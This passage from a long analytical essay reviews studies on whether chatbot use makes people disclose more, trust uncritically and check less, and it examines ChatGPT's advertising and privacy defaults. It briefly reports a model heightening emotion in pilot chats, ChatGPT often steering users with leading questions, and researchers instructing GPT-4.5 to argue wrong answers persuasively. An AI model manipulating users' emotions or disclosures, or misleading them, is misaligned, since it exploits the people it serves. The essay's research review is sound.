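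A bigger problem is that the topics changed daily. The appendix lists them in this order: the ingredients of a healthy relationship, how people show appreciation, boundaries with someone who drains them, a time when someone hurt them, and a difficult conversation they need to have. If everyone took them in that order, even a person who never became more open would have had more to tell on the fourth day than on the first. Help with planning a conversation is also easier to act on than help with describing an ideal relationship, which could explain why the advice seemed more useful by the end.

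Akbulut and colleagues attribute these rises to repeated exposure. They may be right, but varying the order of topics between participants would have been a simple way to test this.

The changing topics cannot explain why disclosures rose faster with memory, because all three groups discussed the same things. But the statistical evidence for this difference is weak, because the researchers had not registered the comparison in advance and ran many others without correcting for multiple comparisons. Over the whole week, the memory group's average was higher by 0.3 disclosures, which just missed significance after they made that correction. It is reasonable to think that a chatbot with a memory leads people to disclose slightly more, but someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the figure.

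### What people came to find acceptable

Before the first session and after the last, participants rated how comfortable they were with four statements about what it is acceptable for people to do with AI. Comfort with people seeking advice from AI rose by only 0.17 points, compared with 0.45 for emotional support, 0.47 for friendship and 0.74 for sharing intimate information about oneself. If the question used the same seven-point scale as the one next to it in the appendix, 0.74 is about an eighth of the distance from one end to the other.

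Unlike the surveys of resignation, the experiment had the same people answer the same question before and after a week of use, and the question was about what people in general may do, not their own plans. The chatbot was instructed to help with the day's topic, not to argue that confiding in AI is fine. The shift was also about as large without personalisation as with it, so ordinary conversation seems to have been enough.

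In the DeepMind experiment, people's stated standards changed clearly, but their behaviour changed by less than one disclosure in most cases. This is almost the reverse of the three-week app experiment, in which students approved more risky permissions but still said they were worried about them.

It is uncertain how much of that change came from the conversations, because no group spent the week without AI. Some people may give a more relaxed answer the second time they see a question. Others may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. And when a well-known company pays people to tell a chatbot about a painful memory, it has already implied that doing so is acceptable. A comparison group could have written about the same topics in a private diary for the same 15 minutes a day, then answered the same questions.

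People also tend to approve of what they have just done. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for more than an hour over the week has a reason to decide that doing so is all right. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because everyday users could come to approve of disclosure in the same way, and that would be one of the ways people learn the lesson.

Individual changes also varied a good deal around the average. The published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so many participants probably did not change their view at all, and some moved the other way. The experiment did not include a follow-up a month later.

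The question did not mention the company behind the AI, so the answers don't show whether people became more willing to accept data collection by businesses, which was Turow's subject. A woman may think it normal to tell a chatbot about her divorce and still be furious if the company uses the conversation to choose her adverts. Respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* made a similar distinction. They judged transfers of chatbot data more appropriate when the user had given informed consent, when the data was anonymous, or when someone had removed the personal information. Nothing else the survey varied made a difference. On average, they were also unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email or search history in return for better features, or even for a subscription worth $200 a month.

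The DeepMind participants had an ethics board and a promise of confidentiality, which is much of what those respondents wanted. They may have learned that a chatbot responds fairly well to what they tell it without changing their minds about what its owner may do.

There is a little evidence on whether participants, on reflection, were comfortable with what they had shared. The researchers asked whether they regretted sharing information, and the three groups gave similar answers. After explaining the purpose of the study, the researchers offered to delete people's data, and they mention only one person who accepted. This suggests that few participants were unhappy. But the explanation also said that the team would anonymise the conversations and delete them after the analysis, which is more reassuring than most companies' terms.

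### Asking a friend instead

People who learn to take their problems to a chatbot might become less willing to take them to anyone else. Before and after the study, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking for personal advice from an acquaintance, a friend, an expert such as a therapist, and a chatbot. After five days, the chatbot was rated highest. In the group without personalisation, friends and experts scored about 0.6 to 0.7 points lower than the chatbot on the seven-point scale, and acquaintances almost 1.3 points lower, after adjusting for each person's earlier answers.

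Akbulut and colleagues conclude that comfort with human advisers fell, except among people whose chatbot had the survey profile. The published comparison supports a weaker claim, because it measures comfort with human advisers relative to comfort with the chatbot. The result would look much the same if comfort with human advisers had stayed constant and comfort with the chatbot had risen. The first questionnaire also asked about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, while the second asked about the one the person had just used for five days. Most people are more at ease with an adviser they have met, so the change in wording could itself have raised reported comfort with the chatbot.

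The profile group ended the week 0.3 points more comfortable with experts than the group without personalisation. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a profile feels like a machine and so does not replace a person, whereas one that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more human. This does not easily explain why people whose chatbot remembered nothing showed the same pattern as those whose chatbot had a memory, since the one without a memory was surely the least like a friend.

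### Personalisation did less than expected

Participants noticed the personalisation and rated both personalised versions as knowing them considerably better than the plain one. But they felt no closer to those versions and found them no friendlier or creepier. In a final task, participants listed uses for a paperclip and could borrow from 20 AI suggestions, half of which were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Personalisation did not lead people to accept more of the impossible ones. The experiment was large enough to detect moderate effects but could have missed small ones.

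After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take advice than the plain group. They scored 0.3 to 0.4 points lower, about as much as the plain group gained all week. The researchers wonder whether people dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. That could be true of the version with a profile, but on the first day the version with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on. A footnote in the paper acknowledges that the difference may come from the longer instructions that both personalised versions received.

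The memory group's disclosures grew faster than the plain group's, but its members did not rate their conversations as any deeper or more intimate. One possible explanation is that people lose track of how much they have shared. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), an interview study, almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One said it was easy to give away medical history by accident "when you're caught up in the conversation", especially when talking aloud.

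Most of the gap probably exists simply because the effect was too small for people to notice. Memory added about 0.4 disclosures to the rise between the first day and the fifth. The two measures also capture different things. Five opinions about punctuality count for more than one sentence about a father's affair, even though the sentence about the affair is more intimate. Akbulut and colleagues say someone needs to read the disclosures and judge how revealing they were before concluding that people misperceive them.

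Commercial chatbots might well get people to reveal more than this one did. In a pilot, the researchers saw the model heighten the emotion in some conversations, so they told it to stop. They also told it not to ask leading questions or end every turn with a question. The donated histories showed that this kind of steering is common in ChatGPT.

### Four weeks of warm and cold chatbots

Five days may be too short to see people get used to anything. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of one model by adding a fixed pattern, at different strengths, to its internal activity. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have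 had its own experiences. Half of the participants discussed personal and emotional matters, and the other half debated government policy. Half of all participants had a version with memory.

Each week, participants rated how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts with the chatbot. The average was 68 out of 100 across all versions, and it was only 2.5 points higher for warm versions than for cold ones. The topic mattered more. After a week, people discussing personal matters were 4 points more comfortable than people debating policy, and after four weeks the gap was 9 points.

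This is better evidence than the rise in the DeepMind experiment that practice makes disclosure easier. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of conversation, and both groups answered the same questions equally often. Participants also picked each day's subject from a menu, so the researchers weren't leading them towards more painful ones. Even so, the gap could have grown partly because people who debated policy for a month became less inclined to tell the chatbot anything personal. Feeling more comfortable also doesn't necessarily mean disclosing more.

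As in the DeepMind experiment, memory made little difference to most outcomes, although people could easily tell whether their chatbot had it. Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, those with a warm version were noticeably more likely to believe that it remembered them, perhaps because they took its warmth as a sign of memory.

Kirk and colleagues did find habituation to the pleasure of the conversation. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Participants also felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, though most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Their sense of being understood declined over the month, whereas closeness in the DeepMind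 experiment rose from day to day. The questions differed between the two studies, but a five-day study could easily record an early rise and miss a later fall.

The month also changed people's views of AI in general. Participants with a warm version were about 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, and 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had just one session and answered the same questions a month later. Their answers showed no detectable difference between the warm and cold versions.

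It is unclear whether these beliefs take repetition to form, because the people with daily sessions answered on their last day, while the others had gone a month without the chatbot. The effect of a single session might have worn off, and the effect of twenty might too. To settle this, the researchers would have to question the daily group again after a month's break.

### More comfortable, but writing less

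Comfort with disclosure also grew in a much smaller study, *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026). In it, 24 students talked to a voice assistant with a memory for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. Of five ratings, including enjoyment and familiarity, only comfort with disclosure rose reliably, by 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale. When a student felt remembered in one session, they tended to feel more comfortable disclosing in the next.

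Everyone in that study had the version with memory, so the study can't show that memory caused the change. Students were more likely to feel remembered after a session they had enjoyed, which suggests that the feeling partly reflects how well the conversations are going. After the assistant forgot the name of one student's cat and repeated its questions, the student gave up on building a relationship with it and used it for speaking practice instead.

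Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, found the opposite trend when they gave 19 people an emotional support chatbot for two weeks. Participants used it as often at the end as at the beginning and rated it slightly more helpful. But their accounts of what had happened to them became about 3.4% shorter each day, and were more than a third shorter on the last day than on the first.

In interviews, participants gave two reasons. Some had become more efficient. One tried to "use as few words as possible" while keeping the context, and another opened briefly and waited for the chatbot to ask questions. Others had lost interest, including one who shared less after repeatedly getting the same advice. The chatbot also carried a short summary from session to session, which may have made some explanations unnecessary, though 12 of the 19 complained that it forgot things.

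A shorter message, such as "Fought with Dad again", may contain as much personal information as a longer one. So these results don't contradict a rise in disclosure, but they do show that message length would be a misleading measure of openness. The study also had no control group and only 19 participants. A better source may be *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which describes a four-week experiment with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. Researchers could count the disclosures in those messages day by day.

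### Habits people bring with them

Anyone who joins such a study has probably used a chatbot before. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had an AI companion to chat once a week with a plain, unfamiliar bot. Participants saw the bot and their companion quite differently at first, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week. This is some evidence that expectations formed with one chatbot carry over to another, which was the last of the five tests for a hidden curriculum. It may also mean that some people rate any chatbot generously once they have settled in.

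The DeepMind researchers found that their results mostly held when they accounted for how often people used AI outside the study, which gives more confidence in the comparisons between groups. But this adjustment can't show how experienced users behaved when they were new to AI, and people who were going to lose their reluctance quickly may have lost it long before the first session.

Paying people to talk about relationships also produces conversations that many of them would not otherwise have had. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants used ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Emotional support was involved in 43% of conversations when the researchers told participants to discuss personal topics, and in just under 10% when participants could talk about anything.

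Outside an experiment, people can also stop using chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them responded to a follow-up, and 108 of those had given up chatbots altogether.

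## Advisers that are always wrong: is unchecked trust learned through use?

In *Tailored to you*, people became slightly more willing to act on a chatbot's advice over five days. But advice about a difficult friend has no known right answer, so the study couldn't show whether they trusted it too much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers and telling some chatbots to argue for wrong answers. Most people trusted the chatbots from the first conversation, and they became more careful only if they were told afterwards that the advice had been wrong.

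### Four experiments

Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated how sure they were. For example, they had to decide which is smoother relative to its size, a billiard ball or the Earth. The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and in the first experiment participants got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing.

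Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed adviser did so twice, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the person's original answer. The researchers counted how many people gave in to see whether the adviser's record had made a difference.

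In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. It was told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to make things up. As feedback, participants in some groups saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many people accepted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
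|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | Chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (140 adults) | Chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 (123 adults) | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments ended with a question the person had been very unsure about, so many people would have changed their answer anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have done so in the first experiment. The third experiment was a much harder test for the adviser because it ended with the question each student had been most sure about and had answered correctly. Every adviser, including the helpful one, argued for the wrong answer to that question.

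### What feedback changed

In the third experiment, students were on average 95% sure of their answer to the last question. With feedback, 67% of them still gave up that answer after advice from the helpful adviser, which had been right all four times before, and 21% did after advice from the unhelpful one, which had been wrong all four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

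The students without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations, right answers persuaded them 81% of the time and wrong ones 48%. But rejecting a wrong answer didn't make them more suspicious of the next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

Feedback made people more suspicious, but their behaviour changed less than their opinions. After the first experiment, students rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation. The unhelpful adviser scored 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of the students who rated it had just accepted its last answer.

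Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is "lost rather than gained". The high starting point is well supported, since 83% of people in the fourth experiment gave in to the chatbot the first time it disagreed with them, before it had any track record. The claim that trust is not gained is less certain. In the third experiment, 67% of students followed the helpful adviser after seeing it proved right four times, compared with 38% of students who had not seen this. This comparison was not a planned test, but with about 50 students in each group, a 29-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The second experiment left little room for such an increase, since 90% of people gave in to a helpful adviser even without feedback.

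So people can probably learn to trust a chatbot by using it, if they find out that its answers were right. The students in that group had good reason to believe the adviser, and two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer as a result.

### Where the trust came from

A hidden curriculum requires people's behaviour to change with repeated use, and without feedback it mostly did not. The one exception was students in the third experiment who talked to a helpful adviser. The rate at which they adopted its answers rose from 65% to 100% over the first four conversations. But the 100% figure comes from only 18 conversations, and the rate fell to 38% on the fifth question.

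The experiments therefore support the claim that people brought their trust to the conversation and that use without feedback failed to correct it, rather than the claim that use taught them to trust. Using chatbots less would help if use taught trust. But if use only fails to correct it, people could ask half as many questions and remain just as credulous, because they would still need to hear about the errors.

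Still, the students' trust must have come from somewhere, and earlier use is an obvious possible source. Many had probably asked ChatGPT hundreds of questions beforehand, and most of the answers may well have been right. To test this, researchers could recruit people who have never used a chatbot, give a random half of them one for six months, and then hold a single conversation with everyone. If the new users gave in more often than the others, using the chatbot would have taught them to do so.

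Some of the apparent trust is also a response to a good argument. In the third experiment, another 217 students had no conversation and saw only a one-line message saying that, according to the "LLM Assistant", a certain answer was correct. Without feedback, this message persuaded 16–19% of them on the last question, less than half the share persuaded by the conversations. That figure is the better measure of deference because the message contained no argument, and it is still well above the 3% or so who would have switched by chance.

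### Advisers in the laboratory and outside it

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Across the five conversations, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the person and the adviser agreed from the start.

The human advisers were not experts. They had answered the same questions about as badly as everyone else, and 48% of the time they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's, and some invented bad arguments for correct answers, such as that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". These differences may explain why a good record helped the chatbot so much but hardly helped the humans. The comparison shows that people believe a chatbot more readily than a random stranger, but it doesn't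 test whether they would believe it more readily than an expert such as a pharmacist.

Other features of the experiments probably made people easier to persuade. Nobody earned anything for a correct answer, and the questions were hard and on topics few people have strong feelings about. In comparable persuasion studies, people typically shift by about 5–15 percentage points. In the final conversation of these experiments, the helpful chatbot with feedback shifted people's confidence by an average of 48 points in the first experiment, 61 in the third and 82 in the fourth. All five conversations took place in one sitting, and most lasted a minute or two, so they can't show what happens over months.

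The greatest difference from ordinary life is that the researchers had told the chatbots which side to argue. No popular chatbot is wrong every time, and according to Jones and colleagues, these models could answer the questions correctly when they weren't assigned a side. A student who gets half of such questions right would normally do well to accept the chatbot's answer. In the fourth experiment, where half of the advisers were always right and the others were right half the time, people's accuracy on the first four questions rose from 50% to 69% after the conversations. Their high initial trust may have been a sensible habit that worked against them when the advisers were always wrong.

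### How often would a user find an error?

Outside a laboratory, nobody marks the answers, so people often discover errors only by checking. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and a user checks one in twenty, chosen at random. She will then find an error once in every 200 answers on average (1/10 × 1/20). Over 100 answers, she has about a 61% chance of finding no errors, (1 − 1/200)¹⁰⁰, although around ten of the answers will be wrong.

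| Chance of finding no error in 100 answers | Checks 1 in 20 | Checks 1 in 5 | Checks half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 answer in 10 is wrong | 61% | 13% | Under 1% |
| 1 answer in 50 is wrong | 90% | 67% | 37% |

A user who checks this rarely learns little from finding no errors. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten answers is wrong, she would have to check 29 and find them all correct. If she checks one answer in twenty, that takes 580 answers. The people who donated their ChatGPT histories averaged about 115 exchanges a month. At that rate she would need about five months, and the company might have changed the model by then.

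The table also shows that as models improve and errors become rarer, people who check at the same rate come across fewer errors and get less practice at recognising them.

Some errors are obvious without a check, such as code that doesn't run. Others are easy to mistake for correct answers. If the woman with the ache in her side rests for three days and the pain goes, she may conclude the chatbot was right about the pulled muscle, but a small kidney stone could have passed in the same time. Jones and colleagues add that feedback on career or financial advice often comes late and has many possible causes, and that some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

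When people do learn whether an answer is right, that seems to outweigh other cues. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's answer about gardening, maths or medicine, in most cases with a confidence rating or sources. These additions slightly affected people's opinion of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people found out whether the answer was right.

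### Do people check?

In the same project, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and only 14 said they always did. The rest said they sometimes did, mostly by searching online or looking at the sources the chatbot gave. Of all respondents, 81% said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the past month, so most of them were getting at least some feedback.

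Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 frequent chatbot users whether they double-check information before acting on it, and 67% said they do. Those who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say so (correlation 0.01). Pyae argues that checking has become a routine for these users and is compatible with trust. If so, people also check for reasons other than distrust, and some may keep checking a chatbot they have come to like.

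The result is tentative. Most respondents were students, largely in computing and engineering, and a single question measured each attitude. When Pyae left out five people who had given the same answer to every item, the correlation moved to −0.12. That is still too small to distinguish from zero in a sample this size, but it is consistent with a modest tendency for people who trust more to check less.

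In other surveys, people appear much less careful. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. That is almost the same percentage as Pyae reports for the opposite behaviour. Both figures can be true, because most people check some answers and not others, and their reply depends on which ones the question brings to mind.

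Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, to describe in their own words how they dealt with false answers. One person would "never trust ChatGPT" on important matters outside their own knowledge, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and decisions about what to buy. About one in nine described deliberately adjusting their trust in this way. 49% said encountering such errors had not changed their trust, and 31% said their trust had fallen a lot. Some of the second group had not known that chatbots invent things until the questionnaire showed them an example. In an interview for Warren and colleagues, a 17-year-old imagined a chatbot giving a wrong answer marked as highly confident and said, "I would probably not use AI again." The survey by Ryser and colleagues suggests that many people who encounter real errors are more forgiving.

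All of these studies rely on what people say about themselves. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) instead recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answer to each, three of which were wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Some people always checked and others never did. Participants' existing opinions of chatbots mattered more than anything about the particular answer.

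That conflicts with Pyae's finding that trust and checking are unrelated, and a log of visited pages is better evidence than one survey item. However, people may check more than usual when they know that software is recording them. Stable differences between people fit poorly with the idea that chatbots gradually teach everyone to stop checking, though the participants' earlier experience may have shaped their opinions.

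Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted another AI system got more answers right, while those who searched the web did not. The worked example was therefore optimistic in assuming that checks always catch errors. If half of the user's checks missed the error, her chance of finding no errors in 100 answers would rise from 61% to 78%.

Only one of these projects, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), followed a group over several months. It surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times in about half a year. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. By the end, people turned to AI more often for difficult problems than for simple ones (74% against 57%), and answers to difficult problems are harder to check. On the hardest of four maths problems, 48% of answers were correct. People's confidence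 in their answers was about 35 points higher than that, but they were less confident that they could prove them right.

These figures describe a situation in which errors would be hard to notice, but they don't show that use made anyone check less. The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, not all the same people, and no comparison group.

### Following advice about one's own life

Getting a physics puzzle wrong in an experiment has no consequences. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined decisions that matter more. Of 2,302 British adults, most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and the rest about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, as did 60% of those who had talked about hobbies. The second figure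 suggests that part of the first reflects how readily people say yes to this question.

One conversation was enough to produce these rates, which fits the idea that people arrive ready to trust. People with more chatbot experience were slightly more likely to follow the advice. This may be because using chatbots encourages deference, but people who find chatbot advice helpful would also be more likely to keep using them.

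People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice, which Luettgau and colleagues see as a possible sign of miscalibration. But calibration depends on how often the advice is right, and very little of it seems to have been dangerous. An automatic filter screened every message, and the researchers later reviewed the flagged ones and found that 0.09% of all the model's messages were potentially harmful. Harmless advice can still be wrong, though. It would be more worrying if people skipped checks on serious matters, but how often they followed advice doesn't show whether they first asked a doctor or a friend.

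In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether a chatbot's past advice affects how far people follow it. In their second study, 490 people saw three pieces of advice from a chatbot. For half of them, the advice was absurd. For example, when someone asked about teammates who weren't pulling their weight, the chatbot recommended holding daily interpretive dance sessions and keeping at least three kinds of potted plants. People rated the absurd advice very poorly. They then read a sensible-sounding recommendation from the same chatbot on a dilemma, such as whether to break a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 when someone online would pay $300. The chatbot's bad record made no detectable difference to how far they changed their minds.

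These people could tell without feedback that the earlier advice was bad, and they still judged the next piece separately. That can be reasonable when the new advice includes good reasons, since an argument's quality doesn't depend on who makes it. But in a third study, with 663 people, good reasons didn't seem to make the advice more persuasive. A chatbot's recommendation to take the $300 moved people about 7 points towards taking it on a 100-point scale when the chatbot only restated the dilemma, and no further when it gave good reasons. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, similarly found that people accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a person.

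Absurd reasons did make a difference. When the chatbot warned that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, people moved about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues think people glance at each piece of advice and accept it if it "seems good enough". People checking this way would notice the sentient laptop but would be unlikely to notice a wrong drug dose in a well-written paragraph, where nothing looks odd.

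### When not checking makes sense

Skipping a check is reasonable when the effort of checking outweighs the harm it is likely to prevent. If one answer in fifty is wrong and a check takes three minutes, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would be worse than losing two and a half hours. Few mistakes about what to use instead of buttermilk are that bad. A mistake about whether two medicines are safe together could be far worse, and would justify a check even if the chatbot were wrong only once in several thousand answers.

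Current models get most everyday factual questions right, so many people who don't check such answers trust them about as much as they should. The respondent who relied on ChatGPT for purchases but not for important and unfamiliar matters had a sensible rule, but it depends on people recognising which answers are important. A sore calf after a long flight may seem trivial to someone who doesn't know that it can be a sign of a blood clot.

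People also have options between checking every answer and simply accepting it. The philosophical paper *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues for a "total evidence" view, on which a person weighs an AI's answer together with everything else they know. On this view, the student who was 95% sure of an answer should have given that confidence some weight when the chatbot disagreed. But confidence is an imperfect guide, because 45% of the answers that people in these experiments gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

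People who want to know how far to trust a chatbot could pick 30 of their own recent questions at random and look up all the answers in one weekend. This would give them better evidence than a few scattered checks, and they could repeat it when the company releases a new model. Testing medical questions and recipes in separate batches would be better still, since a chatbot that is reliable about one may not be reliable about the other.

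## Advertising in ChatGPT: what happens to what users say, and what they are told

OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. Much like Turow's shops, it can now earn money by matching what people tell ChatGPT to things they might buy. But OpenAI publishes long explanations of how it chooses the ads. People learn a hidden curriculum "without being told", so whether ChatGPT's ads teach one depends on what OpenAI tells users and which users it tells.

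Only adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, see ads. The first brands each had to commit at least $200,000, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. By May, any American business could register to buy ads itself. OpenAI aims to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Ads spread to eight more countries by mid-August, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and to 31 European countries at the end of that month. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* puts the total at over 40 countries, and by then tens of thousands of marketers had advertised on ChatGPT.

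### One message on the free plan

Suppose a man in Ohio tells ChatGPT that he has slept about four hours a night since his divorce in March, and asks what he can do about it. He is on the Free plan and has never changed a setting. The table shows what happens to his message, according to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and help pages.

| What happens to the message | Default | Where OpenAI explains it | How he can refuse |
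|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stores it | Until he deletes it | Privacy policy | Delete the chat, or use Temporary Chat |
| ChatGPT may remember it in later chats | On | Privacy policy, memory help pages | Turn memory off and delete what it has saved |
| OpenAI may train models on it | On | Privacy policy | Opt out in the data controls, or use Temporary Chat |
| It can help choose an ad in the same chat | On | Ads help page, ad settings | Pay for Plus, accept a more limited free plan, or use Temporary Chat |
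| It can help choose ads in later chats | On | Ads help page, ad settings | Turn off ad personalisation, or just the use of past chats and memory |

Deleting the chat may not delete everything the man told ChatGPT. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. But OpenAI warns in *How does Reference saved memories work* that deleting a chat doesn't remove the memories ChatGPT saved from it. If ChatGPT has noted that the man is divorced, he has to delete that note as well, and turning memory off won't delete it. A newer control turns memory off and deletes the saved notes together, but OpenAI says it leaves past chats in place. If he let OpenAI train its models on his chats, and it had already removed his identity from this one and separated it from his account, deleting the original won't delete that copy.

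Temporary Chat avoids most of this. The conversation stays out of his history, OpenAI doesn't train on it, and no ads appear. But he has to choose it before he starts typing, and someone who begins with a general question about sleep may not expect to bring up the divorce four messages later.

The answer about his sleep probably has no ad under it. OpenAI says in *Ads in ChatGPT* that ads are not eligible to appear near sensitive topics such as personal health and mental health. The next evening, however, he asks for help choosing a mattress. In *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, Pogorelec (2026) uses this as an example of a question that could bring up an ad.

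OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the mattress ad can draw on what he said the night before. With the default settings, it may use "select signals" from past chats and memory. The rule about sensitive topics covers where ads appear, but the help page doesn't explain whether a conversation too sensitive to carry an ad can influence an ad in the next one. OpenAI says in its US policy that it doesn't "process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". That suggests it shouldn't use his insomnia to choose ads, but whether it could use his divorce is less clear.

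With personalisation on, OpenAI also counts ChatGPT's personalised replies as part of the current chat when it chooses an ad. If ChatGPT remembers the divorce and suggests a smaller mattress now that he sleeps alone, that suggestion could indirectly affect which ad he sees, even though he never mentioned the divorce that evening.

If he then buys the mattress from the advertiser, the shop may report the sale to OpenAI. OpenAI first stated this explicitly in its US privacy policy on 30 April, almost three months after the ads began, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). The same update covered the limited identifiers, such as cookie IDs, that OpenAI gives marketing partners so that it can advertise its own products on other websites. The Keyword reports that these marketing cookies are on by default for free users, who can opt out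 in their settings.

### When do earlier chats count?

Press accounts conflict on whether ChatGPT uses past chats to choose ads. Pogorelec wrote on 31 August that what ChatGPT remembers from earlier chats "doesn't come into it, at least not yet". But OpenAI had named past chats as one of the things it matched ads to when it announced the American launch in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

Both are right, about different users. In *ChatGPT-Werbung*, Cornelißen (2026) traces the confusion to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which the company updated on 24 August and which gives people on the Free plan three possibilities:

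- They can consent to personalised ads, and then OpenAI may use their past chats, their history with ads and information from advertisers.
- They can have generic ads, which OpenAI chooses from the current chat, their location, the time of day and the type of device.
- They can have no ads, in return for additional limits on the free service.

Reports that OpenAI doesn't use past chats for advertising are about users who see generic ads. In Europe, the use of chats for advertising was hardly an issue until August. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* notes that the previous European policy, from June, didn't list advertising among the purposes for which OpenAI processed personal data.

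As of October, OpenAI's help page also said that personalised ads were "not initially available" in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so a German user's old conversations should not have affected which ads they saw. The United Kingdom is outside that area. Digiday reports that British users who consent get ads based on past chats and memory, while those who refuse get generic ones.

In the United States, personalisation is on by default. OpenAI's pages imply this by explaining how to turn it off and showing a settings screen with both switches on. Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026) states it outright. The man in Ohio therefore has to find a setting to turn personalisation off, whereas OpenAI has to ask a woman in Leeds for permission to turn it on. That difference matters a great deal if most people take whichever option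 needs the fewest clicks, as they did with cookie banners.

Neither of them can use the personalisation setting to stop ads based on the current chat. In Europe, OpenAI justifies the generic ads by "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. Cornelißen points out that no regulator or court has confirmed OpenAI's view of the law.

Both can get rid of ads without paying. They open the ad settings, choose to change plan and accept lower message limits. They may also lose features such as image generation. When they reach a limit, they may see a banner offering to upgrade or to turn the ads back on. Like shoppers without a loyalty card, people who refuse ads get worse terms, and the banner can remind them of this each time they run out of messages. Someone who turns the ads back on after several reminders may have changed their mind about advertising, or may just need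 an answer.

The European terms are not stricter in every respect. OpenAI tells Americans that it may use advertisers' purchase data to measure and improve how well ads work, while it tells Europeans that such data also helps it show more relevant ads, with their consent.

### Advertisers can bring their own lists

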